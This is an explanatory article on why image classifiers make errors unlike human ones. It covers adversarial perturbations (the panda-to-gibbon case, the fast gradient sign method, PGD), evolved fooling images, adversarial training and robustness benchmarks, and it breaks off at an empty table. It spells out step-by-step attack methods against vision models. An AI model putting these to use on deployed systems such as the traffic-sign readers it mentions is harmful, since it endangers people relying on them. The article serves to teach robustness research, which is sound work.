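# Why neural networks misread images in ways people do not: adversarial images and reliance on superficial features

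## How image classifiers work and what makes an error look alien

An image classifier is a program that chooses a label for a picture from a fixed list, such as "school bus", "ostrich" or "gibbon". For more than a decade the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, programs controlled by millions of numbers that a computer adjusts using labelled photographs. These networks can match people on ordinary pictures, but they also make mistakes that people find baffling. An attacker can change a network's label for a photograph of a panda from "panda" to "gibbon" by adding a pattern too faint for anyone to notice. A network may also label a square of coloured static "armadillo".

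*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) explains why these errors matter for security and psychology. An attacker could alter a street sign so that an autonomous vehicle misreads it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have used image networks as models of human vision because the networks predict some human behaviour and brain activity. That use looks doubtful if the networks classify images in a way no person would.

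### From pixels to probabilities

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a common format in which each number runs from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a photograph enters as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, none of which marks where an animal ends and the grass behind it begins.

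The network works on the numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (setting negative results to zero, for instance) and hands the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for every label on the list. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

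p(label i) = e^(score i) ÷ the sum of e^(score j) over all labels j

Suppose the list has only three labels, and a picture gets scores of 5 for "panda", 3 for "gibbon" and 1 for "school bus". The probabilities are about 87%, 12% and under 2%. If something in the picture raises the gibbon score from 3 to 6, the probability of "gibbon" rises to 73%.

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label. The classifier divides 100% among the labels on its list whatever the picture contains, so unless its designers add a label for "none of these", even a picture with none of the listed objects gets one of their labels. High confidence means that one label scored well above the rest, but that label can still be wrong.

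Training starts with random weights, so the network's first answers are random. For each labelled photograph, the computer calculates a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.14 if that probability was 87%, and more than 3.9 if it was under 2%. The computer then calculates the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. It nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next photographs.

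The loss depends only on the label. It has no term for shape, fur or the number of legs, so a network can lower it by using any property of the pictures that helps predict the labels, whether or not a person would use that property. In this field, a feature is any such property that a network detects and uses as evidence.

The same calculation also works on the picture. If the weights stay fixed, the gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each pixel value, and each entry measures how a slight change to that value would affect the probability of a chosen label. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains how an attacker can use this gradient. The attacker starts with a picture of an airplane, finds the direction of change that makes "cat" more probable, and changes the pixels slightly in that direction. Most methods for deliberately making a network err are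 versions of this step.

### CNNs, vision transformers and ImageNet

Two designs dominate the research. A convolutional neural network, or CNN, slides small filters across the image. A filter might cover 3 by 3 pixels, and its output at each position measures how strongly one local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, appears there. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier layers, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Because the same filter passes over the whole image, a pattern that moves left produces the same response further left.

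*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. This network cuts the image into square tiles, often 16 pixels on a side, and adds a learned code for position to each one. A 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 tiles, each represented by a list of 768 numbers. An operation called attention then compares every tile with every other, so opposite corners of the picture can affect each other from the first layer on. Unlike a CNN, which has the importance of neighbouring pixels built into its design, a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from the data. As a result, vision transformers trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable CNNs. With 14 to 300 million training images the gap closed, and the best model reached 88.55% accuracy.

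Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. "Trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on a benchmark with 1.3 million images and 1,000 labels, drawn from a much larger database (one version has 14 million images and about 21,000 labels), as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. The benchmark was part of an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than fifty institutions took part.

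The turning point was a CNN with 60 million weights, described by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). On the 2010 photographs, its first choice was wrong 39.7% of the time, and its top five choices missed the right label 18.9% of the time, considerably better than earlier results. Birchfield reports that the winning top-five error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. This comparison makes the networks look slightly better than they are, because the labels include breeds such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", and some of the human errors probably come more from not knowing dog breeds than from misreading the image. Still, by 2017 lower accuracy could no longer explain why networks err so differently from people.

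### What counts as an adversarial image

An adversarial image is one that somebody has made or altered so that a network misclassifies it. The usual wording, given by OpenAI, is an input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reject two additions often made to this definition in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

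One addition to the definition of an adversarial image is that people and machines must disagree about it. An image that misled both would then not count, so adversarial images for people would be impossible by definition. Elsayed and colleagues wanted to test whether such images exist, so they could not use a definition that ruled them out. They compare the task to deciding whether a number is prime. People in a hurry often get this wrong, but a machine should give the correct answer rather than the popular one. The other addition, that the change must be invisible, would also rule out adversarial images for people, because a change that alters what a person takes the picture to show has altered what that person perceives.

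Deciding whether a classifier has mislabelled a photograph with added noise is harder than deciding whether a number is prime, because the altered photograph no longer records a real scene and its true label is not obvious. Elsayed and colleagues take the label that people gave to the clean original and assume that a small change leaves it correct. This uses human judgement to set the correct label, but leaves open whether people would also misread the altered image. Zhou and Firestone use a looser definition, in which an image is adversarial partly because a person would not be expected to choose the machine's label, though they add that the definition is not fully settled.

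The stricter definition is more useful for comparing networks with people because it doesn't settle the comparison in advance. It has to be broadened to cover images like the coloured static, which have no clean original and for which any confident label is a mistake.

### How people misperceive

People and CNNs take in images differently. A CNN receives the whole image at one resolution. The human eye, according to Elsayed and colleagues, has high resolution only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, and it moves to inspect a scene. The visual cortex also has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones, while the CNNs in their study passed information in only one direction. Because of these differences, people and CNNs probably don't make all the same mistakes, though people also make several well-known kinds of mistakes.

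The most familiar illusions involve size and brightness. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines lie between a pair of converging ones, and the upper line looks longer. *Effects of Color and Luminance Contrast on Size Perception* sets out a common explanation, which is that the brain corrects apparent size for distance. The converging lines suggest depth, so the upper line seems further away and the correction enlarges it. In the psychologist Ted Adelson's checkerboard, a dark square and a light square in shadow send the same amount of light to the eye but look different. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, objects to calling this an error, because on a real checkerboard one square would be dark and the other light, so the observer has the surfaces right. This is a good objection, and it applies to much of what people call illusion, where the visual system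 applies a rule that works well in ordinary scenes to a drawing that lacks the usual information.

Ambiguous figures lack information in a more obvious way. The Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing, appears to face down and to the left, then up and to the right, which an opaque cube in a room hardly ever does. The lines on the paper fit both orientations equally well.

Seeing a face in a piece of fruit or a tree is closer to a classifier's mistake, because the observer detects something that isn't there. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) asked 20 people to rate from 0 to 10 how easily they could see a face in a picture. Objects with an illusory face averaged 6.27, similar objects without one 0.70, and real faces 9.96. Recordings of brain activity showed that the response to an illusory face was at first more like the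 response to a real face than to an ordinary object. Within about 250 milliseconds, it had become like the response to an ordinary object.

Camouflage makes people miss objects or find them more slowly, rather than see objects that aren't there. In *Disruptive coloration and binocular disparity*, Adams, Graf and Anderson (2019) had volunteers search for snakes in computer-generated leaf litter. Markings that imitate the edge of an object added about 436 milliseconds to the search when both eyes received the same flat image. When each eye received its own view, which gave the scene depth, the delay shrank to about 96 milliseconds and was not statistically reliable. Wrong answers were rare in both conditions, at 3.5% of trials.

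People do make outright errors when they see a scene only briefly. Skog, Schofield and Meese (2025), in *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes*, showed people scenes for 100 milliseconds, followed each with a burst of visual noise, and offered 14 possible answers. Average accuracy ranged from 46.0% to 82.6%, depending on whether the scene was viewed from the ground or from the air and whether the viewer was a novice or a professional surveyor. About 72% of the confusions were between two natural scenes or between two man-made ones. Novices viewing scenes from the air sometimes confused natural scenes with man-made ones, mistaking a beach for a highway, but even that error is easy to understand because both can be long pale strips.

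### Alien-seeming errors, systematic errors and understanding

An error is alien-seeming if a person with time to look would rarely make it and the wrong label has no evident connection with what is in the picture. Mistaking a beach for a highway meets neither condition. Mistaking a panda for a gibbon because of invisible noise meets both, even though the two are animals, because nothing a person can see has changed. The term describes how an error seems to people, and a label that looks arbitrary may still rest on something real in the image.

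The errors are "systematic" in the sense that a known procedure produces them on demand and they often recur in other networks. *Adversarial examples in the physical world (2016)* reports evidence of both. Networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. So a general weakness to disturbance cannot be the cause, and the direction of the change matters more than its size. An image made to mislead one network also often misleads a second, which researchers call transfer. Transfer would be hard to explain if each network had its own unrelated faults.

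Many writers conclude that a network making such errors does not understand what it labels. This claim is too vague to check as it stands, but at least three things people do when they recognise an object can serve as tests.

People can recognize an object even when its image changes. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* lists the usual changes as viewing angle, position, size and lighting. Faint noise is another such change, since it doesn't alter the object itself. The hard part is ignoring these differences while still telling similar objects apart. Networks have some of this tolerance. *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* reports that neurons in a monkey's visual cortex become tolerant to size and position first and to rotation and viewpoint later, and that deep networks show a similar order. People's tolerance also has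 limits, since their accuracy drops for aerial views. Comparing networks with people therefore means asking which changes alter the label and how large those changes must be.

People also use the arrangement of an object's parts. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) cut pictures of objects with illusory faces into quarters and shuffled them. The average rating for how easily people could see a face fell from 7.23 to 1.84 out of 10. Monkeys' face cells, neurons that respond strongly to faces, were less affected. They kept between 37% and 57% of their preference for these pictures over similar objects, while the human ratings kept about 15% of theirs. Most of the cells' preference came from the parts that served as eyes. So part of a primate's visual system can respond largely to individual parts even when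 human perception depends on how they are arranged. An equivalent experiment on a network would rearrange the parts and measure how far the network's confidence falls.

Finally, people can withhold a label when no object is present. A standard classifier has no such option, but it can spread its probability thinly across its labels, and it should do so when a picture contains nothing on its list. An even spread over 1,000 labels gives each one 0.1%. People are not perfect at this, since they sometimes see faces in objects. But Wardle and colleagues point out that people perceive the object and the face at once, so someone who sees a face in a piece of fruit still sees the fruit.

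## A panda classified as a gibbon: errors from changes too small to see

### The search for the smallest change

People can still recognise a panda when a little noise is added to the photograph. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first showed how badly image networks can fail at this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had a computer search for the smallest change to each photograph that would make the network give a wrong label of their choice.

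Call the photograph x, the change r and the chosen wrong label l. The computer looks for the r that makes this sum as small as possible, while keeping every pixel value within its normal range:

c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is the one used in training, but with the wrong label in place of the right one, so lowering it makes the wrong label more probable. The first term keeps the change small, and the number c sets the balance between that term and the loss. The researchers tried different values of c to find the smallest change that still produced the wrong label. This is slow, because each photograph needs many rounds of calculation, and it may not find the smallest possible change. Even so, it found changes that made the 2012 CNN of Krizhevsky and colleagues label a series of photographs as ostriches, although the network had labelled the originals correctly and the altered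 versions looked the same.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested a network on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and found that small adversarial changes caused more errors than strong random noise. The network still got about half of the digits right when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read them. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although the changes to those were less than a tenth as large.

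The altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. In one test, the researchers split the MNIST training digits in two, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second half, and then made adversarial digits for the first network. The second network misclassified 26% of these digits, and the third, which shared no training images with the first, misclassified 6%. Random noise of the same strength caused errors on 2% to 3% of digits. When the researchers enlarged the changes by about 60%, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while equally strong random noise still caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits. The enlarged changes were still far too small to stop a person reading the digit.

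Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images lie in "pockets" of image space. These pockets would be so improbable that ordinary test sets almost never contain an image from one, but so numerous that nearly every photograph is close to one, much as every number is close to a fraction. This would explain why nobody had noticed the problem. It does not explain very well why an image that fools one network can also fool another, because there is no obvious reason for networks with different irregularities to have pockets in the same places.

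### From panda to gibbon in one step

The panda example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which replaced the long search with a single calculation. GoogLeNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern alone, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" (a kind of worm) rather than "gibbon", with only 8.2% confidence.

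The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale. This is about one step on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, the smallest difference such a file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to changes below the precision of its input, since a camera or a file format would discard them.

To find the pattern, they fixed the network's weights and asked how the loss for the correct label, J, depends on the picture. For a small change η (eta), the loss is roughly its old value plus one term for each of the n pixel values:

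J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the gradient, which measure how steeply the loss rises with each pixel value. The attacker may change every value by at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation's limit. Because each η appears in its own term, the attacker can choose them one at a time. Where g is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where g is negative, it is −ε. The whole perturbation is then

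η = ε × sign(gradient of J with respect to x)

and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the g's. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation per picture. A pixel value with a tiny gradient changes by as much as one with a large gradient, since the limit applies to each value separately and there is nothing to gain by holding back.

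This formula makes "panda" less probable without aiming for a particular wrong label, unlike the search that produced the ostrich labels. "Gibbon" happened to become the most probable label.

### How tiny changes add up

A score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values shows why this works. Suppose there are 150,528 pixel values, as in a typical ImageNet picture, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each pixel value that has a positive weight by 0.007 and lowers each one that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.007 = 0.00007 to the score, but together they add 150,528 × 0.00007, or about 10.5.

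In the three-label example from the previous section, "gibbon" had a score of 3 and a probability of about 12%. If its score rises by 10.5 and the other scores stay the same, its probability becomes 99.98%. The scores for the real panda image shifted by a similar amount. "Gibbon" started with at most 42.3%, the probability not assigned to "panda", and "panda" ended with at most 0.7%, so the gap between their scores must have changed by more than 5.

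Random noise of the same size is harmless because its effects on the score nearly cancel. If the attacker chose the sign of each change by tossing a coin, about half the changes would raise the score and the other half would lower it. The net shift typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388 here, so the shift would be about 388 × 0.00007, or roughly 0.03, which would move "gibbon" from 11.7% to 12.0%. To match the aligned pattern, random noise would have to be 388 times as strong, or about 2.7 per pixel value, but the entire range from black to white is only about 1.8 on the same scale.

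For n inputs with an average weight size of m, the aligned change moves the score by ε × m × n. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", the hiding of a message in a picture, because the weighted sum responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when the picture contains much stronger signals.

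The parts of a deep network are close to weighted sums, although the whole network is not one. The usual non-linear step sets negative results to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and engineers chose it partly because networks that behave almost linearly are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity.

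A simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after an attack with the fast gradient sign method, so the weakness does not require a deep network. For this kind of classifier, the method finds the exact worst change within the size limit. A deeper network of a type called maxout misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes to the digits were visible, at a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits easily.

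They also tracked the scores for one digit as they increased the size of the perturbation. The scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of sizes. This counts against the idea that adversarial images lie in small pockets, because it means the direction of a change matters more than the exact image it reaches. Consistent with this, networks trained on digits with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about as many as a network without this training, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

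Different networks often agree on the wrong label too. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the digits made to fool the maxout network to a simple linear classifier. When both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a much less linear network, whose units respond only near particular stored patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues thought ordinary networks share mistakes because they all come to resemble the same linear classifier, but acknowledged that this does not explain every shared mistake. A later explanation is that transfer comes from features in the training pictures, as discussed in the section on networks that learn from mislabelled images.

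### Where the linear account falls short

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the linear account. A network built from weighted sums and the zeroing of negative numbers is exactly linear within small regions of image space, with a kink at each border between regions. If the account were strictly true, a picture and its fast-gradient-sign version would lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the path between them than in a random direction.

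The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account, but the finding rules out only the strict version. A line with hundreds of slight kinks can still be almost straight, and tiny changes can add up as long as the loss keeps rising along the way. The straight-looking score curves that Goodfellow and colleagues plotted suggest that it often does.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a finding that is harder to reconcile with the linear account. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient, which would lower the loss if the loss were linear. Larger perturbations also matched the gradient less closely. So the linear account describes one easy way to find adversarial images, but it would not predict some others.

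It also leaves open why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit in this way. Some researchers look for the answer in the training pictures, and others in geometry. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation: the images a network confidently assigns to any one label fill so much of image space that every photograph lies close to some of them.

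### A theorem about random convolutional networks

A CNN can have this weakness before any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved this in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* for networks with random weights, which is what "most" means in the title. For any input with values between −1 and 1, if the network's weights are drawn at random from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, a single gradient step of limited length changes the label with probability at least 0.95.

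If most of the input values are not close to zero, the length of this step is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of inputs and ‖x‖ is the length of the picture as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared values). For d = 150,528, √d is about 388, so the step is about 1/388 of the picture's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. Ignoring that constant, a smaller step would generally not be enough.

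The theorem applies only to networks that choose between two labels, according to whether a single output is positive or negative. The network must have a fixed number of layers, and the number of values it calculates at each position in the image must not increase too much from one layer to the next. Its non-linear step must be smooth, which excludes the common one that sets negative numbers to zero but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for the common version, but they have not proved this.

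The proof shows that, with high probability, the output for the original picture is at most some number a and the gradient there is at least some number C. The gradient also changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the picture, so it stays at or above 2C/3 over that distance. Following the gradient that far therefore moves the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output changes sign and the label flips.

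The proof depends on the slope staying nearly constant over a short distance, which is a mild form of linearity. This gives the linear account some support, but only for untrained networks, because the theorem doesn't cover the weights that training produces. Adversarial training shows that some trained networks are much more resistant than others.

### The attack in many steps

The fast gradient sign method uses only the slope at the original photograph. If the slope changes along the way, a single large step may miss the worst changes. A stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the slope after each one. It is known as projected gradient descent, or PGD, and it goes as follows:

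1. Start with the photograph plus a random perturbation within the limit ε.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value of the current image.
3. Move every value by a small amount α (alpha) in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε away from the original photograph, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection". Values below black or above white also go back into range.
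5. Return to step 2 and repeat for a chosen number of rounds. A thorough attacker then starts again from another random perturbation and keeps the most damaging image.

With a limit of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere from 96 to 104. Suppose the attack starts this pixel at 102 and α is 1. If the gradient is positive three times in a row, the value rises to 103, 104 and then 105, and the projection sets it back to 104. If the gradient later turns negative, the value comes down again, whereas the one-step method cannot make this correction.

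Mądry and colleagues ran this attack, PGD, from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses were very similar. An ordinary picture therefore has many adversarial versions close by, most of them about equally damaging. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their runs might have missed much more damaging images in isolated spots.

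### Training on attacked images

The obvious defence is to train the network on adversarial images with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this, but their search for adversarial images was too slow to make it practical. Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step method to generate new adversarial digits throughout training, and the maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still confident in its remaining mistakes, at 81.4% on average.

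Mądry and colleagues turned this defence, adversarial training, into a precise goal:

minimise over the weights: the average over training images of [ the maximum over allowed perturbations δ of loss(weights, x + δ, correct label) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ (delta) within the limit that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the worst version of each picture. In practice, the computer runs PGD on each batch of training pictures against the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, and repeats the process on the next batch with the new weights. This takes a lot of computation because every PGD step needs its own gradient calculation.

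If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no allowed perturbation can change its label. But PGD cannot prove that the maximum is small, because there may be worse perturbations than the ones it finds. Testing has the same problem. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, researchers can only count the pictures on which their attacks fail, so the measured figure is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

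The first results were good on simple pictures and mediocre on harder ones. The best MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs with ten labels, accuracy under the same kind of attack was 46%. It was 64% when the attacker could not see the network's weights and had to use images made for other networks. Larger networks resisted better. Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their findings suggested secure networks were "within reach", which now looks too optimistic.

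### Robust accuracy in 2026 and its cost

On ImageNet, researchers usually test with a limit of 4/255, so each pixel value may change by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. A picture counts as safe only if all four fail. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the stronger networks, all adversarially trained with three PGD steps per picture. The researchers checked the networks' scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

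| Network | Design | Ordinary accuracy | Under 100-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | vision transformer | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | vision transformer | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Swin-L's 62.3% is far above the robust accuracy of an undefended network, which is typically near zero. Salvatore and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, at a limit of 8/255. Still, an attacker can change Swin-L's label on more than a fifth of the pictures it normally gets right. The two most resistant networks in the table are a vision transformer and a CNN, only 2.2 points apart under AutoAttack, so the choice of design does not determine robustness by itself. Size may matter more, since these two have more than twice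 as many weights as the others.

Making networks resistant to attack also lowers their accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with normally trained networks of the same designs. The robust networks averaged 46.69% accuracy under attack and 73.12% on unaltered pictures, the latter 8.52 percentage points below their counterparts. These differences ranged from a loss of 20.51 points to a gain of 0.39. The true loss may be somewhat larger, because some of the figures for normal training come from older recipes that researchers have since improved.

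This loss of ordinary accuracy was not apparent at first. On MNIST, adversarial training slightly lowered the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on ordinary images, from 0.94% to 0.84%. On photographs, robust networks still lose some ordinary accuracy, but less than they used to. According to Bunzel, the average ordinary accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

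Bunzel took the networks from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this kind of test. In July 2026 its top ImageNet entry was a modified Swin-L with 78.80% ordinary and 62.12% robust accuracy. The robust figure is practically the same as the 62.3% in the table, which has a margin of error of about three points because it comes from a sample of 1,000 pictures. The newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

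Nearly all the ImageNet networks on the leaderboard learned only from the standard training pictures. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, got a higher score by training a vision transformer with about a billion weights on far more data, about a billion images. It labelled 71.0% of the test photographs correctly under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. For the other 29%, either the network gets the label wrong to begin with or an attacker can make it wrong with a change that a person would hardly notice. Reznik and colleagues used human volunteers to test whether the networks that do resist such changes see pictures as people do.

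## Meaningless patterns classified as objects with high confidence

The attacks described so far begin with a picture of something, but a classifier can also confidently label an image in which people see no object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images for most of the 1,000 ImageNet labels and named them fooling images. They mainly targeted a copy of Krizhevsky and colleagues' 2012 CNN. They had hoped to generate recognisable pictures but got mostly stripes, grids and static.

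### Evolving an image for every label

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, a search that makes random changes and keeps the improvements. For each label, the algorithm stores the image that has received the highest confidence so far. In each round it picks a stored image at random, alters it slightly and runs the network on the result. The altered image replaces the stored image for any label where it gets higher confidence. The search needs only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients.

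The search for these images used two encodings. The direct encoding has three numbers for each pixel, which start out random and change independently, so the images look like television static. The indirect encoding is a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, and the search alters this network instead of the pixels. Its building blocks include sine waves and bell curves, so its pictures tend to have symmetry and repeated motifs. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had already used this encoding to breed pictures of objects that people recognise.

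A network trained on handwritten digits classified static as digits with 99.99% confidence within 50 generations. The ImageNet network was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the labels was 21.59%, although 45 labels reached at least 99%. With the indirect encoding, the median reached 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. The same network's median confidence on real photographs was 86.7% when its label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong, so a user who trusted only confident answers would have accepted many of the fooling images.

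The patterns share some features with the objects they are labelled as. The image labelled "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish one label from the others, not everything a typical object has. They thought people would not name these objects without being told the label, and Zhou and Firestone later tested this with volunteers.

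The search did worst on dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that ImageNet has many similar breeds, so a pattern that raises the score for one kind of spaniel also raises it for another, and the two labels share the probability. The other is that the network saw more pictures of dogs and cats in training and so learned them better.

Fooling images also transfer between networks, but only partly. When two ImageNet networks had the same design but different random starting weights, they gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved for one of them, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6.1%. Agreement between networks of different designs was lower, about 19%, but far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels. So the patterns seem to contain some features that many networks use and others that work on only one.

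### Repeated parts

Many of the evolved images repeat a motif across the whole picture. The indirect encoding favours repetition anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies to test whether they affected the network's confidence. In many images the confidence fell slightly, which shows that the extra copies had raised it.

If the network were checking for a whole fox, scattering a dozen ears across a picture should lower its confidence rather than raise it. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than an object's overall structure. The design of a CNN makes this plausible, because each filter responds to every copy of a motif. If later layers add up these responses, more copies produce a higher score, unless the network has learned to count them or check where they are.

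The small drops do not show how much each copy contributed, because confidence near 100% changes very little even when the label's score changes a lot. A fall from 99.99% to 99%, for example, means the label's score has dropped by about 4.6 relative to the others. The test also leaves each motif intact, so the network could still be using the arrangement of parts within it. This makes the test weaker evidence that networks ignore structure altogether, though it is good evidence that they add up recurring features.

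### Why a classifier does not reject non-objects

Ordinary ImageNet training only requires a network to distinguish baseballs from the 999 other classes. If red stitching on white is enough to do this, the network gains little by also detecting the ball's round shape. No training image shows the stitching without a ball, so training never penalises the network for classifying stitching alone as a baseball.

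Nguyen and colleagues describe this as the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model estimates p(label | image), the probability of a label given an image, and so divides all possible images among its labels, including images unlike any in its training data. A generative model also estimates p(image), the probability of the image itself, and could discount a confident label when p(image) is low. That would not necessarily solve the problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) point out in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that later generative models have also given high probabilities to unfamiliar kinds of image.

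Hein and colleagues proved that for networks that compute weighted sums and set negative numbers to zero, confidence approaches 100% far from the training data. When all the values of almost any input are multiplied by a larger and larger number, the input eventually stays within a single region where the network is exactly linear, so every score changes at a constant rate. Unless two labels have identical rates, which is very unlikely, the gap between the top score and the rest keeps growing. With two labels, a gap of 10 gives 99.995% confidence.

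The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot grow without limit, but it does show that these networks have no built-in tendency to become less certain as inputs become stranger. Some other classifiers do have this tendency, such as radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples and give nearly equal probabilities to all labels when the input is far from all of them.

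Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a label for fooling images and retraining. This failed on digits, where newly evolved images still reached a median confidence of 99.15% after 15 rounds of evolving images and adding them to the training set. On ImageNet, the median fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images. It had learned to detect the style of the encoding rather than the absence of an object.

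Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give every class equal probability when shown a noise image. Networks trained only on noise still made confident mistakes on images close to the noise, so they used a version of PGD to find the most confidently labelled image near each noise image and trained on that. This lowered confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections, while the error rate on the original task stayed similar.

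### The dimension of a network's concept

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much of image space a network assigns to a label. They define the network's "perceptual manifold" for a label such as "cat" as the set of all possible images that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that makes "cat" more probable, keeping pixel values within their normal range, until the confidence passes 90%.

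They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along perpendicular directions in image space:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3² ÷ 3 = 3. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound here, because a reliable estimate would need far too many samples. The participation ratios were:

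| Network | Pixel values per image | Confident set | Photographs of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
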